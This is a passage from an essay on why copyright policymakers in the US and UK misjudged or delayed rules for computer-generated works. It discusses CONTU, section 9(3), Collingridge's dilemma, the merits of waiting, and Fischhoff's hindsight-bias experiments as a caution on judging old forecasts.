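CONTU's mistake is better explained by its comparison of the computer with a camera, which fits the machine but not the program. A computer does nothing without a program, and a program contains choices. The commissioners wrote that computers vastly extend human powers to "calculate, select, rearrange, display, design", and then insisted that "it is a human power they extend". But selecting, arranging and designing are among the acts that earn a person copyright. The commissioners themselves cited a ruling that someone who laid out an answer sheet for a machine to read had shown enough originality for copyright. A program that lays out such a sheet carries out the same kind of act, and calling the power human does not identify which human made the choices.

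But this conclusion did not necessarily follow from the analogy. The 1965 examiners also compared the computer to a typewriter, yet they asked whether a machine might have conceived the work.

Interest groups strongly influenced what officials discussed. Their dispute over copying existing works led to the creation of CONTU, and the commission spent very little time on works made by machines.

But in Britain lobbyists had the opposite effect and put computer output on the government's agenda. Lobbying also does not explain why the Office of Technology Assessment took up co-creation by computers, since hardly anybody was yet disputing such output. Lobbying therefore does more to explain which questions officials considered than whether they answered them well. It explains why they did not discuss machines that flood a market with new songs, since in 1967 no trade association represented people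 who were losing sales to such machines.

The remaining explanation, that nobody had a duty to look again, fits the United States after 1978. CONTU advised keeping watch but set no date, and the Copyright Office did not begin a full study until 2023. Something similar may be happening in Britain. In October 2026, a House of Commons committee asked which minister was responsible for AI and copyright, and when a consultation on digital replicas, due that summer, would begin.

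Yet Britain's treatment of section 9(3) is also the clearest counterexample. The government reviewed the rule twice within five years without a statutory deadline, but the reviews achieved little because nobody had collected evidence in the meantime.

### The case for waiting

The officials who did nothing have a strong defence, because waiting did little harm for about four decades. Bridy wrote in *Coding Creativity* that for policymakers the question had always been "within view but never actually pressing". People who made art and music with computers could generally register their work under their own names. The companies most clearly harmed were Telstra and Acohs in Australia.

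Waiting also looks better when compared with the law Congress would have passed. In 1978 it would probably have followed its commission's advice and made the person who employs the computer the author of a computer-made work. That rule would have seemed harmless for forty years. But from about 2022 it would have given anyone who typed a line into an image service a copyright lasting their lifetime and decades beyond, and companies and users would by now have come to rely on it. Because Congress left the law alone, the Copyright Office could look at generated pictures before deciding how to treat them.

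Because Britain legislated early, a later change in the test of originality may have left section 9(3) with nothing to protect. The section's fifty-year term is also dated. In the UK Government's recent consultation, some respondents who wanted a reformed right suggested two to ten years.

David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described the general problem now named after him. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes him as saying that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is apparent, change has become slow and expensive. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the need cannot be foreseen early because the technology is still changing, and its effects become clear only when people have built it into products, used it on a large scale and come to depend on it.

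Collingridge's dilemma is that a technology's effects are hard to predict early on, and the technology is hard to control once people depend on it. For the ownership of output, only the first half has come true so far. Officials in 1978 could not have known how many pictures people would one day generate, but the law on those pictures is still fairly easy to change in 2026 because few companies seem to depend on owning them. Computer code may be the exception.

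The use of existing works for training is a much better example of the dilemma. In 1976, Congress could have written a rule on machines that learn from books without upsetting anybody, because nobody was selling such a machine, but for the same reason nobody asked for a rule. Fifty years later, companies have built their products on millions of books and pictures. The UK Government found no consensus on what to do, and noted that developers can train their models in whichever country has the most permissive law.

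Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. By that standard, leaving the law alone in 1978 was a good decision, and would have remained so whatever machines later did. The same standard does not excuse the Copyright Office's failure to keep count, since the Office could have added a question to its form and removed it at any time. Bridy also said that policymakers should not ignore the challenge just because it had never been pressing.

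Waiting also does more harm than it used to. Guadamuz describes a new habit on social media, where people reply to popular AI videos by saying they will copy them because they have no copyright. They may be wrong about a particular video, since its maker may have edited it heavily or written the script, but a maker who wants to object has very little law to rely on.

### Judging with the outcome known

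Anyone who evaluates old predictions in 2026 knows how things turned out, and that knowledge distorts judgment. Fischhoff measured this distortion in three experiments with Israeli students in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003).

In the first experiment, students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and then estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups, mostly of about twenty students each, read the same passage with a final sentence stating one of the outcomes as fact. That sentence was false for three of these groups.

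Students who read no ending gave a British victory a 34% chance, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. For a Gurkha victory, the figures were 21% and 38%. Fischhoff ran six versions with four different events, making 24 such comparisons. In every one, people who had read an outcome rated it more likely, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

In the second experiment, 80 students read a passage with an ending and had to answer as they would have without it. The instruction made almost no difference, and the average gap was still 9.2 points. In the third, 94 students guessed how other students, who did not know the ending, had answered. Those who knew an ending guessed as if the others shared some of their hindsight, and the gap was 8.7 points.

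Later research suggests a weaker effect. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a small overall correlation of 0.17. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work. It records two, from 2024 and 2025, as failures, but the third, from 2021 with 890 participants, found a clear effect of 0.6 standard deviations. The bias is probably real, though its size in any one case is hard to know.

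Another of Fischhoff's results is more worrying for anyone reading old reports. The students' beliefs about the outcome changed which facts looked important to them. They had also rated the relevance of each fact in the passage on a seven-point scale. Students who believed that the British had won gave 5.8 to the fact that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Those who believed that the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.1, and those who did not know the outcome gave it 4.3.

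The choice of predictions in the table has the same weakness. People searching old reports in 2026 look for passages about misleading applications or creative programs because they know these now matter, and forecasts that came to nothing are easily forgotten. The table has fourteen predictions by eleven forecasters, nearly all of them American or British. Apart from the early claims about machines, the predictions all come from a single field of law. They are enough to test an explanation against a counterexample, but not to estimate how often officials are right.

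One way to guard against hindsight is to ask whether a criticism would hold if generative models had never arrived. The criticism that CONTU generalised from the computers of 1978 clearly would, because the reasoning was bad at the time. So would the criticism that the Copyright Office never counted computer-made works, since its own examiners had predicted an increase.

The complaint that the commissioners overlooked the Harvard hymn program of 1957 is weaker. By 1978 researchers had published a great deal about computers, and an experiment with 37 hymn tunes stands out mainly because we now know that learning from examples was the method that worked.
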